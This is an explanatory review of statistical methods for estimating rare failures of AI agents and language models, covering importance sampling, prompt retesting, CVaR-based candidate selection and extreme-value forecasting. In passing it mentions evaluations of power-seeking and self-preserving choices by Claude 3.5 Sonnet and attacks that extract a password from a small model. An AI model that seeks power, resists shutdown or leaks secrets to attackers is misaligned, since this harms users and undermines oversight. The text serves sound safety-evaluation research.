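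To need fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the same model and reweight them. An answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If the original gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the less safe version gives it 1 time in 10, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001. They also blend the original model's word predictions into those of the less safe version, a form of defensive sampling.

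The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The method also worked at least as well as ordinary sampling for flattery and made-up facts, in tests with 20 leading questions for each.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. When the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the brute-force test produces only about one on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which that test produced no harmful answers, so their comparison provides little evidence about whether the estimates for those requests were too high or too low.

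An accurate estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to a slightly different prompt. The researchers had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Luck may have inflated that figure, since it is the highest of 25 estimates, but the estimates for many requests shifted by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator therefore still needs many scenarios, however efficiently they can test each one. Angell and colleagues go on to use extreme value methods to predict the riskiest of a set of unseen prompts.

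#### Applying it to agents

The method requires the model's weights, so it won't work on a vendor's closed product. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. For longer interactions, Angell and colleagues give a formula in which the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. User and tool responses cancel out if they react the same way to both models.

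But products of many weights can become extreme. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by a factor of two at each step, they can differ by a factor of about a million after 20 steps. A few runs could then dominate the estimate. Mixing helps, but an agent that makes hundreds of decisions would need a proposal very close to the original model, which wouldn't fail much more often than the original does.

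#### Claims of larger savings

In a later forum post, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of it in a series of steps. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, the estimate for the next step would be 0.01%. They report that this method needs up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and does better than importance sampling.

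The observed trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Pernice and Aranguri say that this pattern may not hold elsewhere. If the line bends, extra samples won't correct the estimate. Importance sampling doesn't have this source of error.

The 30-fold saving applies to separating requests that the model never complied with in 100,000 attempts from those it complied with at least once. It doesn't reflect how accurate the estimated probabilities are, since a method that overestimated every probability tenfold would get the same score. The experiment used 200 requests and one small model, Qwen 3 4B. The result supports using the method to decide which requests to investigate, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to certify an agent.

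The 2026 preprint *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* argues that comparisons of estimation methods should reflect the consequences of their errors, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste auditing effort. It also notes that importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero.

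In a preprint, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using the less safe model by generating every answer with the original model. They pause partway through and shift the remaining budget to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by signals inside the model. This removes the problem of mismatched models, although an unfinished answer that looks harmless may still get too little of the budget. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

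### Choosing which prompts to repeat

An evaluator without access to the weights can still choose which prompts to run more often. Broadwater's earlier experiment repeated each prompt up to 100 times, which is too many for a large benchmark. In another preprint, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) use a short first test to try to predict which prompts will fail later.

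They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five answers to each. They then trained a classifier to predict failures from the prompts' text and used it to rank the prompts that had produced no failure. They checked the ranking against a separate test with 150 answers per prompt.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
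| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures found by retesting the top tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Retesting the top-ranked tenth of the clean prompts would find roughly twice as many hidden failures as retesting a random tenth, which would find about 10% of them. For Qwen, retesting a tenth would take about 74,000 answers, compared with 738,000 for every clean prompt. A much simpler rule, which ranks prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen.

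Collecting 30 times as many answers hardly changed the unsafe-answer rates, so the extra runs only showed where the failures were. That helps a developer fix them but adds little for someone comparing two candidates' overall failure probabilities.

Retesting only the top tenth also biases any estimate based on the follow-up results. Weighting can't correct this because the other prompts, which include three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, have no chance of a retest. The preprint includes the caveat that discovering failures efficiently does not certify safety. An evaluator who also wants an estimate could give every prompt some chance of a retest, with higher chances for higher-ranked prompts.

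Errors by the automatic judge also matter, because one flagged answer out of 150 is enough to mark a prompt as failing. One of the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, and the judge agreed on 80% of them. About a fifth of the answers the judge flagged were not failures according to the researcher, so some of the "hidden failures" may be the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing which steps to test

So far the evaluator has chosen which scenarios to run from start to finish. With some simulators and language-model workflows, they can also start a run partway through. For example, in a workflow where a model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times, the evaluator can supply an answer and confidence level and ask for only the next review. Bourigault and colleagues developed Tail-Influence Sampling for such cases, to choose which steps to query when estimating one agent's CVaR.

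The number of queries a step deserves depends on how much its outcomes vary and how much that variation affects the worst runs. A step might occur in every run and vary a lot without ever producing a bad result. The procedure is:

1. Run a pilot that queries every step the same number of times.
2. Use the results to build a rough model of the whole workflow, including its return distribution and the cutoff for the worst fraction α of runs.
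3. For each pilot query, calculate how much its outcome would shift the estimated CVaR, adding up the effects of every place where the step recurs. The standard deviation of these shifts is the step's influence score, σ.
4. Divide the remaining queries in proportion to σ, apart from a small share that goes equally to all steps.
5. Estimate CVaR from the new queries only.

If step g gets n_g queries, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ_g²/n_g over all steps. Suppose there are two steps, with σ_g values of 1 and 3, and the evaluator has 400 queries. An even split gives a variance of 1/200 + 9/200 = 0.05. A split of 100 and 300 gives 1/100 + 9/300 = 0.04, which is the lowest possible.

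#### When the pilot misses the rare outcome

The weak point is the pilot. Suppose a step causes a disaster 1% of the time and otherwise always has the same outcome. A pilot that queries the step 20 times has an 82% chance of missing the disaster. The step then scores zero and gets almost none of the remaining queries, even though it matters most.

As a safeguard, Bourigault and colleagues average the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the agent visits each step. Every step then gets at least half of what either method would give it, and with large budgets the variance is at most twice that of the better method. Averaging protects a dangerous step if the agent visits it often. If the agent rarely visits the step and the pilot also misses its danger, both shares are too small.

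The researchers tested the method on an artificial problem with ten steps. The agent visited the steps equally often, and their rewards had the same mean and variance. The steps differed only in their influence on the tail. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true CVaR) relative to splitting the same total budget evenly across the steps. The ranges cover tests with 100 and 400 queries per step.

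| Where the tail influence lies | Influence score alone | With the visit-frequency safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All in one step | 0.16–0.22 | 0.27–0.37 |
| In between | 3.2–3.6 | 1.2–1.7 |
| Equal in all ten steps | 4.3–5.4 | 1.5–2.0 |

When every step mattered equally, an even split of queries was already ideal. The method could only do worse, by using some queries on a pilot and then allocating the rest based on chance differences in its results. The pilot alone would have raised the error to about 1.3 to 1.6 times that of an even split, so most of the added error came from the misdirected queries.

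The gains were clearer in more realistic simulations. For an inventory problem with seasonal demand, the method's error was 34% lower than that of an even split, while the same amount of testing on complete runs gave 2.2 times the even split's error. The method also beat complete runs and visit-based testing in all 18 versions of a problem with supply disruptions. On CliffWalking, a simple grid task where a wrong step leads off a cliff, its error was 76% lower than with complete runs and 41% lower than with visit-based testing.

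The pilot's weakness was clear in language-model workflows with six calls, tested on 50 multiple-choice questions. The influence score alone gave 1.38 times the error of an even split for Qwen3-4B and 1.77 times for GLM4-32B. Visit-based testing had a lower error than the influence score for all six models. With the safeguard, the error fell to between 0.06 and 0.09 times that of an even split, and the combined method was the best for five of the six models.

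On questions about financial reports, the safeguarded method was again far better than an even split, but with Qwen3-4B, complete runs and visit-based testing did even better. That model made so few errors that CVaR was just a rescaled mean, so a tail-specific score provided no extra information. Bourigault and colleagues suggest using the pilot to measure how much the tail and mean scores differ, and choosing between them on that basis.

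These workflows had fewer than 100 distinct steps, many of which recurred. The researchers also sampled from recorded response distributions instead of making live model calls. An agent that edits a large code base rarely returns to exactly the same state, so an evaluator would first have to group similar states, and a poor grouping could hide the dangerous ones.

### Dividing runs among candidates

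An evaluator with several candidates also has to divide the test runs among them. An even split is wasteful, because some candidates are clearly poor after a few runs. If one fails ten times in its first 200 runs, its failure probability is almost certainly above 2.5%. When the limit is 0.5%, another 1,000 runs would be more useful for separating the best two candidates than for testing that one further.

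Statisticians study this as best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler wants to find the best machine with a limited number of plays. An early method for a fixed budget, successive rejects, works in rounds and drops the candidate with the worst average after each one. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* adapts it to CVaR, under the name CVaR-SR. With K candidates and a total of n runs:

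1. Calculate L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.
2. In round k, run every remaining candidate until it has (n − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)) runs in total, rounded up.
3. Estimate each remaining candidate's CVaR from all of its runs, and drop the one with the lowest.
4. After K − 1 rounds, choose the candidate that is left.

For five candidates and 10,000 runs, L is about 1.78 and the schedule is:

| Round | Candidates tested | Total runs for each by the end of the round |
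|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,121 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,402 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,869 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,803 |

The two finalists each get 40% more runs than the 2,000 they would get under an even split. The advantage increases with the number of candidates. With 20, the finalists get about three times as many runs as under an even split.

#### The guarantee

The paper proves an upper limit on the chance that CVaR-SR picks the wrong candidate. In terms of the tail level α, where a smaller α means a smaller fraction of worst runs, it is:

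- P(wrong candidate) ≤ 4K(K − 1) × exp(−(n − K) × α × G / (H × L))

H measures how hard the choice is. Let Δ_i be the gap between the best candidate's CVaR and that of the i-th best candidate. Then H is the largest value of i / min(Δ_i/2, Δ_i²/4) over all candidates except the best, so close competitors make H large. G is a constant that depends on the candidates' return distributions but not on the budget or the CVaR gaps.

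The limit falls exponentially as the budget grows. It also shows why a smaller α makes the choice harder. But an evaluator can't use it to calculate a confidence level, because G and the gaps are unknown before the test. With five candidates, the exponential term is multiplied by 80, so the limit is uninformative until that term is below 1/80.

The proof also requires continuous returns with light tails, which excludes policies A and B. Heavier tails weaken the guarantee further. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) proves that an algorithm's error can't fall exponentially if the algorithm assumes nothing about the tails. It also gives versions of successive rejects that come arbitrarily close to an exponential rate.

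CVaR-SR is one of several options. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) also describes a method that ranks candidates by a quantile, and its error falls exponentially as well. The elimination schedule also affects the result. In one simulation in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023), with ten candidates and 2,500 runs, successive rejects picked the wrong candidate 0.83% of the time, compared with 3.84% for sequential halving and 0.62% for the best of the paper's own methods. These candidates differed in average reward, so the figures don't carry over to rare failures.

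#### Dropping the safest candidate too early

Rare failures make early elimination risky. Suppose four of the five candidates behave like A and one like B, and the evaluator has only 1,000 runs, so each candidate gets 112 in the first round. There is about an 11% chance that none of the four A-like candidates fails, in which case they all score 100 and B, which scores at most 85, is eliminated. B could also be eliminated because it happens to fail once, which brings the chance of dropping the safest candidate in the first round to about 13%. With 10,000 runs, this almost never happens, because each A-like candidate fails five or six times in the first round.

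It is therefore safer to drop a candidate early because it clearly fails too often than because it scored slightly lower in a test where no failures occurred. An evaluator with a small budget could also start with fewer candidates by first using ordinary performance to remove those that can't do the job.

#### Hard scenarios that favour one candidate

Elimination can be combined with importance sampling, but the proposal has to cover the requests on which each candidate fails. Suppose agent X fails on 0.5% of requests, all of them deletions. Agent Y fails on 0.7%, with 0.3 percentage points from deletions and 0.4 from ordinary requests. If an evaluator builds the proposal from X's failures and devotes 99% of a 1,000-run test to deletions, there is a 96% chance that Y won't fail on any ordinary request in the test. Y then appears to fail about 0.3% of the time and looks safer than X, although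 it actually fails more often.

Running both agents on the same scenarios doesn't help, because the scenarios miss Y's main weakness. The evaluator can reduce the problem by building the proposal distribution from the failures of weaker versions of every candidate, where those exist, and by still drawing a substantial share of scenarios directly from the deployment distribution.

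## Forecasting failures rarer than any observed

The methods described so far estimate a failure's probability from failures that happened during testing. When a candidate has had none, the evaluator can still study its near misses. If a delivery robot is often ten minutes late and occasionally three hours late, those delays give some indication of how often it will be ten hours late. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for this kind of extrapolation. Engineers use it to plan flood defences for storms worse than any on record.

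Extrapolating to rarer failures requires outcomes that get worse by degrees. Policy A returns either 100 or −2,000, so a test in which it never fails contains no near misses to extrapolate from.

### Why extreme outcomes follow a common pattern

Suppose an evaluator sets a threshold far into the bad end of a candidate's returns. For each run that falls below it, the excess is the distance between the run's return and the threshold. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 proved that, for a wide range of return distributions, the excesses approach one family of distributions as the threshold becomes more extreme. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

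- P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger ones become rarer.

This makes intuitive sense because, if the excesses settle into one family, moving the threshold further out must give the same family again. The generalised Pareto distribution has this property. Among runs that pass the first threshold by more than d, the remaining excess also follows a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξd.

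The value of ξ determines what kind of tail the candidate has:

- If ξ is negative, there is a worst possible outcome, at a distance of σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so each further step of a fixed size makes an outcome rarer by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Far from the threshold, doubling the excess makes it 16 times rarer when ξ = 0.25, but only four times rarer when ξ = 0.5. At ξ = 1 or above, the tail is too heavy for CVaR to exist.

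### From a fitted tail to a CVaR estimate

The peaks-over-threshold method uses this result to estimate CVaR at a tail level α. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, set it out for losses. For returns, the steps are:

1. Choose a threshold t and find the fraction F of runs that fall below it.
2. Calculate the mean m and variance v of the excesses.
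3. Estimate ξ = (v − m²)/(2v) and σ = m(v + m²)/(2v). This version requires ξ to be below 0.5.
4. Calculate CVaR(α) = t − σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((F/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

A hypothetical delivery robot's return is minus the number of minutes it arrives late. In ordinary traffic, which it meets on 97% of deliveries, its delays are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 minutes. On the other 3% it meets a blocked road, and the average rises to 60 minutes. The evaluator knows none of this and has 1,000 test runs. To set sampling error aside for now, this example assumes the results match the true proportions exactly.

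With a threshold of 25 minutes, F is 9.94%, and the excesses have a mean of 19.9 minutes and a standard deviation of 34.6. These give ξ = 0.33 and σ = 13.3. For the worst 0.01% of runs, F/α is 994 and the estimated CVaR is −583. The true value is −402. Other thresholds give different answers:

| Threshold, minutes late | Runs beyond it | Estimated ξ | CVaR, worst 0.1% | CVaR, worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
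| 10 | 382 | 0.32 | −259 | −559 |
| 25 | 99 | 0.33 | −262 | −583 |
| 60 | 13 | 0.11 | −265 | −443 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.00 | −264 | −402 |
| True value | | | −264 | −402 |

For the worst 0.1% of runs, or one run in 1,000, every threshold gives a nearly correct estimate. The estimates differ noticeably only when the evaluator extrapolates ten times further, to one run in 10,000. At low thresholds, most of the delays above the threshold come from ordinary traffic, and their mixture of short and long delays looks like a heavy tail even though the true tail isn't heavy.

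The 120-minute threshold avoids this error, but it leaves only four runs to fit, so luck would dominate the estimate in a real test. Even with 13 runs, replacing one typical run with a delay of 300 minutes makes the worst-0.01% estimate about 30% worse, and 18% of 1,000-run tests would contain a delay that long.

Davar and colleagues automate the choice of threshold. They try 20 thresholds, from the worst 21% of runs to the worst 2%, and use the one that keeps the most data while passing a statistical test of fit. If none passes, they use the ordinary CVaR estimate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, caution that passing such a test doesn't prove that the tail follows the fitted distribution. An evaluator can at least report the estimate at several thresholds to show how much it changes.

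#### Training with the fitted tail

Both groups developed their methods for training policies rather than choosing among finished ones. Training on CVaR requires a new estimate after every update. In one of Davar and colleagues' experiments, each update used 2,000 simulated runs and the target was the worst 0.2%, so the ordinary estimate depended on four runs. Using the fitted tail instead brought the policy close to the best setting sooner, and the advantage grew as the tail got heavier. But the experiment drew its costs from a generalised Pareto distribution, the ideal case for the method.

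They also tried it on a financial problem, choosing how fully to hedge an option that a bank has sold. The fitted tail again gave smaller errors, especially with 1,000 simulated price paths instead of 10,000. Neither method converged to the true best policy, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the method to neural networks and tested it on a similar hedging problem. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the policies trained with and without the fitted tail did about equally well, with largest losses of 48.8 and 50.1. The researchers then simulated 3,000 paths on which the option's payout was in its top 0.1%. The average loss there was 10.0 with the fitted tail and 17.5 without it.

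They caution that this doesn't show an equal reduction in overall risk. A policy's worst losses don't necessarily occur on the paths with the largest payouts. In a separate training comparison, the two methods also reached similar CVaR on validation data after about 20 of the 50 rounds.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model's answer usually either contains the dangerous information or doesn't, so there are no near misses to measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the bad behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. A plain test would probably record this query as safe, but it is riskier than one with a probability of one in a million.

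The forecast works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

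A straight line here means that the scores have an exponential tail, so the method fixes ξ at zero on this scale instead of estimating it. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast is therefore 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, a probability of about 1 in 60.

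Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The first is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries. The second is the fraction of queries whose probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. The third, the aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer. This risk can be large even if every query is unlikely to produce a bad answer. For example, 100,000 queries with a probability of one in 100,000 each have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer between them.

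#### Tests and errors

For the main tests, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and mostly forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

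The baseline fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, not just the riskiest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: fraction of queries above a set level | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
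| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability, if none in the test passed 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned choices: fraction of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method did better throughout, but its forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The share within a factor of ten was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

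Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in forecasting the probability of a misaligned choice, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Those figures include questions on which at least one test prompt had already made the model choose the misaligned answer. On the questions where none had, which are the ones that need a forecast, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

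In an experiment that resembled a choice between candidates, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack queries for a fixed cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

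Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes a single computation if the evaluator has access to the model's word probabilities. Real instructions can take many forms, so in a smaller test the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in each. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%. An evaluator testing an agent on long tasks would also need repeated runs of each scenario, and even 100 runs for each of 1,000 scenarios would total 100,000.

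### When the forecast is too low

Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest probability for dangerous substances were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explains why the extreme-value method usually overestimates risk. It also finds that the method can underestimate risk when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the test lacks.

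This is an earlier version of a preprint by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The titles differ, but both describe the same analysis, the same training method and the same two main experiments. The November version splits the forecast error into three main parts:

- forecast − actual highest score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term comes from chance in which inputs land in the test and which in deployment. The curvature term arises when the tail isn't a straight line. The occupancy term appears when a rare kind of input turns up only in deployment. It is zero or positive, so it can only lower the forecast.

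The November version also gives more weight to underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection, and forecast how likely a model's reply was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested. The models come from only two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the prompts from one collection, so the 11 results aren't independent. Still, an evaluator can't assume that any error in the forecast will overstate the risk.

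#### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model until the forecast is accurate:

1. Take many sets of tasks that include the rare kinds, and split each at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set.
2. Forecast the deployment set's highest risk scores from the test set's.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast, and repeat with new splits.

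A model could also satisfy this objective by becoming as dangerous as the forecast. In one trial with a fixed split and no safeguard against that outcome, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a risk score.

In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained some. On passwords that Schwarzer and Niekum had held out from training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, or nearly eight for the error itself. Correcting the forecast without changing the model, or training the model only to leak less, reduced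 the squared error less than sixfold.

The practical benefit in that experiment is doubtful. Both kinds of training cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes it too small for an accurate forecast to matter.

The second experiment used an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher return, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. The agent trained for predictability also improved more on its worst held-out layout.

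Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts on the toxic prompts, using the main method, left the model unable to reply normally. They also offer a version that changes the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved forecasts for 33 of the 40 held-out sets.

Applying any of this to a frozen candidate changes it, so it must be tested as a new candidate, and doing so is impossible with a vendor's closed product. The experiments also only went up to models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

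### Choosing by how fast the tail decays

An evaluator who only has to pick the safest candidate may not need an accurate forecast for each one. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, compare how quickly each candidate's tail decays. Let the loss L be the amount by which a run's return falls short of a fixed target. They assume that every candidate has a heavy tail of the following kind, where multiplying a large loss t by x changes its probability by a fixed factor:

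- P(L > tx) / P(L > t) approaches x^(−1/β) as t grows

The tail index β equals ξ when ξ is positive, and a smaller β means that the probability of a loss falls faster as its size grows. Ahn and Kim prove that for sufficiently extreme outcomes, the candidate with the smallest β has the lowest probability of a loss beyond the threshold and the best quantile and CVaR.

Suppose one candidate's losses exceed x with probability x^(−4), so β = 0.25, and a second candidate's with probability x^(−2), so β = 0.5. The evaluator cares about losses above 1,000, which have a probability of one in a trillion for the first and one in a million for the second. After 1,000 runs of each, both will almost certainly have a measured failure rate of zero.

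To estimate β, the evaluator takes the losses above a lower threshold and averages log(loss/threshold). With the largest 100 losses from each candidate, the estimates would typically be 0.25 ± 0.025 and 0.5 ± 0.05, precise enough to tell the candidates apart.

Ahn and Kim's theorem applies when the loss threshold rises as the number of test runs grows. If the threshold rises faster than the number of runs to the power β, where β is the second-smallest index, the probability of picking a wrong candidate approaches 1 when comparing measured failure rates and 0 when comparing indices.

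The first result sounds worse than it is, because the theorem counts a tie as a wrong choice, and an evaluator who broke ties at random would sometimes be right. The result for quantiles and CVaR is also weaker, because the ordinary estimates may eventually find the best candidate too. The index comparison still makes fewer errors when the tests are large enough.

#### The TIRO policy

Ahn and Kim's procedure, TIRO, uses this comparison and also allocates the runs among candidates. It starts with 100 runs of each candidate and estimates their tail indices. It then calculates which division of runs would make the chance of a wrong choice fall fastest, assigns the next batch of 100 accordingly, and repeats until the budget is used up.

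When two candidates share the smallest index, their estimates converge as the number of runs grows, and TIRO chooses wrongly at least half the time. An improved version, I-TIRO, uses the index to extrapolate each candidate's failure probability or quantile from a less extreme level, such as the worst 10% of runs. In simulations with ten candidates that had equal or similar average losses, I-TIRO beat the existing methods whether or not there were ties. All the simulated losses came from distributions that satisfy the heavy-tail assumption.

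The index also doesn't reflect the overall size of the losses. Suppose the first candidate's losses are 100 times larger than before, so they exceed x with probability (100/x)^4. It still has the smaller index, but it is now 100 times more likely than the other candidate to lose over 1,000. It is safer only for losses above 10,000, which have a probability below one in 100 million. I-TIRO's extrapolation accounts for the size of the losses, which is another reason to prefer it.

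Ahn and Kim acknowledge that neither version works for light tails. Any score with a fixed minimum also violates their assumption, because losses then can't grow without limit. Many test scores have such a minimum, including those of policies A, B and C.

### Failures with a different cause

The main objection to all these methods is that a smooth tail fitted to observed failures can't predict a failure with a different cause. Suppose that once in 2,000 deliveries the robot drives into a canal and scores −10,000. There is a 61% chance that a 1,000-run test contains no such accident. In that case, the fitted tail would still give a CVaR of about −264 for the worst 0.1%, while the true value would be about −5,150. A better threshold wouldn't help, because data on late arrivals can't show how often the robot drives into a canal.

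Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. They expect the problem to be common because harmful prompts tend to cluster into distinct kinds of attack.

Elicitation probabilities partly answer the objection, since they can reveal a failure before it has happened in an ordinary test. If the robot has a small chance of missing the turn by the canal on every delivery, repeated runs might show a range of risks across routes. But if it always fails on one route and never elsewhere, the elicitation probability is 100% on that route and zero on the rest. The same is true of the version of policy A that always fails on one scenario in 200, so there is no trend to extrapolate until the test includes such a scenario.

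Jones and colleagues studied only deployments whose queries resemble those in the test. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as real queries come in. The forecast can then include new kinds of failure once their risk starts to show, although for some failures that will be too late.

They also point out that searching directly for failures can't fully replace forecasting, since a search can miss real failures or find some too rare to matter.

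Schwarzer and Niekum's training also helped when the test and deployment inputs came from different sources. In the password game, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, and the improvement was about as large as before. But the training had used samples of those other kinds, so the objection still stands for causes of failure that nobody has thought to sample.

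A plain count of failures covers unknown causes too, provided the test scenarios come from the same distribution as those in deployment. After 1,000 independent runs without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% of deliveries for accidents of all kinds combined. Accidents at that rate would more than fill the worst 0.1% of deliveries, so if −10,000 is the worst possible score, the guaranteed limit on the worst-0.1% CVaR is also −10,000. The fitted tail's −264 is far more useful if lateness is the only thing that can go wrong, but only knowledge of the robot and its routes can support that assumption.

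## Selecting a candidate and certifying the choice

Because of selection bias, the best-scoring candidate in a large group usually looks better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates each fail in 1% of runs, and each is tested on 200 runs. Each has a 13% chance of showing no failures, since 0.99^200 = 0.134. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.134)^20, or 94%. The evaluator deploys that candidate and reports no failures in 200 runs. But it is no safer than the other 19. In the next 200 runs it will fail twice on average, and it has a 13% chance of not failing at all.

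A confidence limit designed for one candidate doesn't solve this, because each extra candidate adds another chance of a false certificate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false certificate among K independent tests, called the family-wise error rate, as 1 − (1 − δ)^K. If 20 candidates are all just over the risk limit and δ = 5%, this chance is 64%.

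### The optimizer's curse

The same error occurs whenever people rank options by imperfect estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named it and showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest illustration, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 20 options, the average excess is 1.87.

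The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the choice then depends less on luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction that a simulation error had made some of their figures for this effect wrong, but that the pattern held.

#### Why tail estimates suffer more

The disappointment grows with the error in the estimates, and tail estimates have large errors. Suppose the 20 candidates are all copies of policy A, which returns 100 in 99.5% of runs and −2,000 in the rest, and each gets 1,000 runs:

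| | True value | Luckiest copy's test result, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 runs | 5 | 1.4 |
| Average return | 89.5 | 97.1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −950 | −192 |

The same luck inflates the average by 7.6 points and the CVaR by 758, because the effect of each failure that happens not to occur is divided by 1,000 runs in the average but by only ten in the CVaR.

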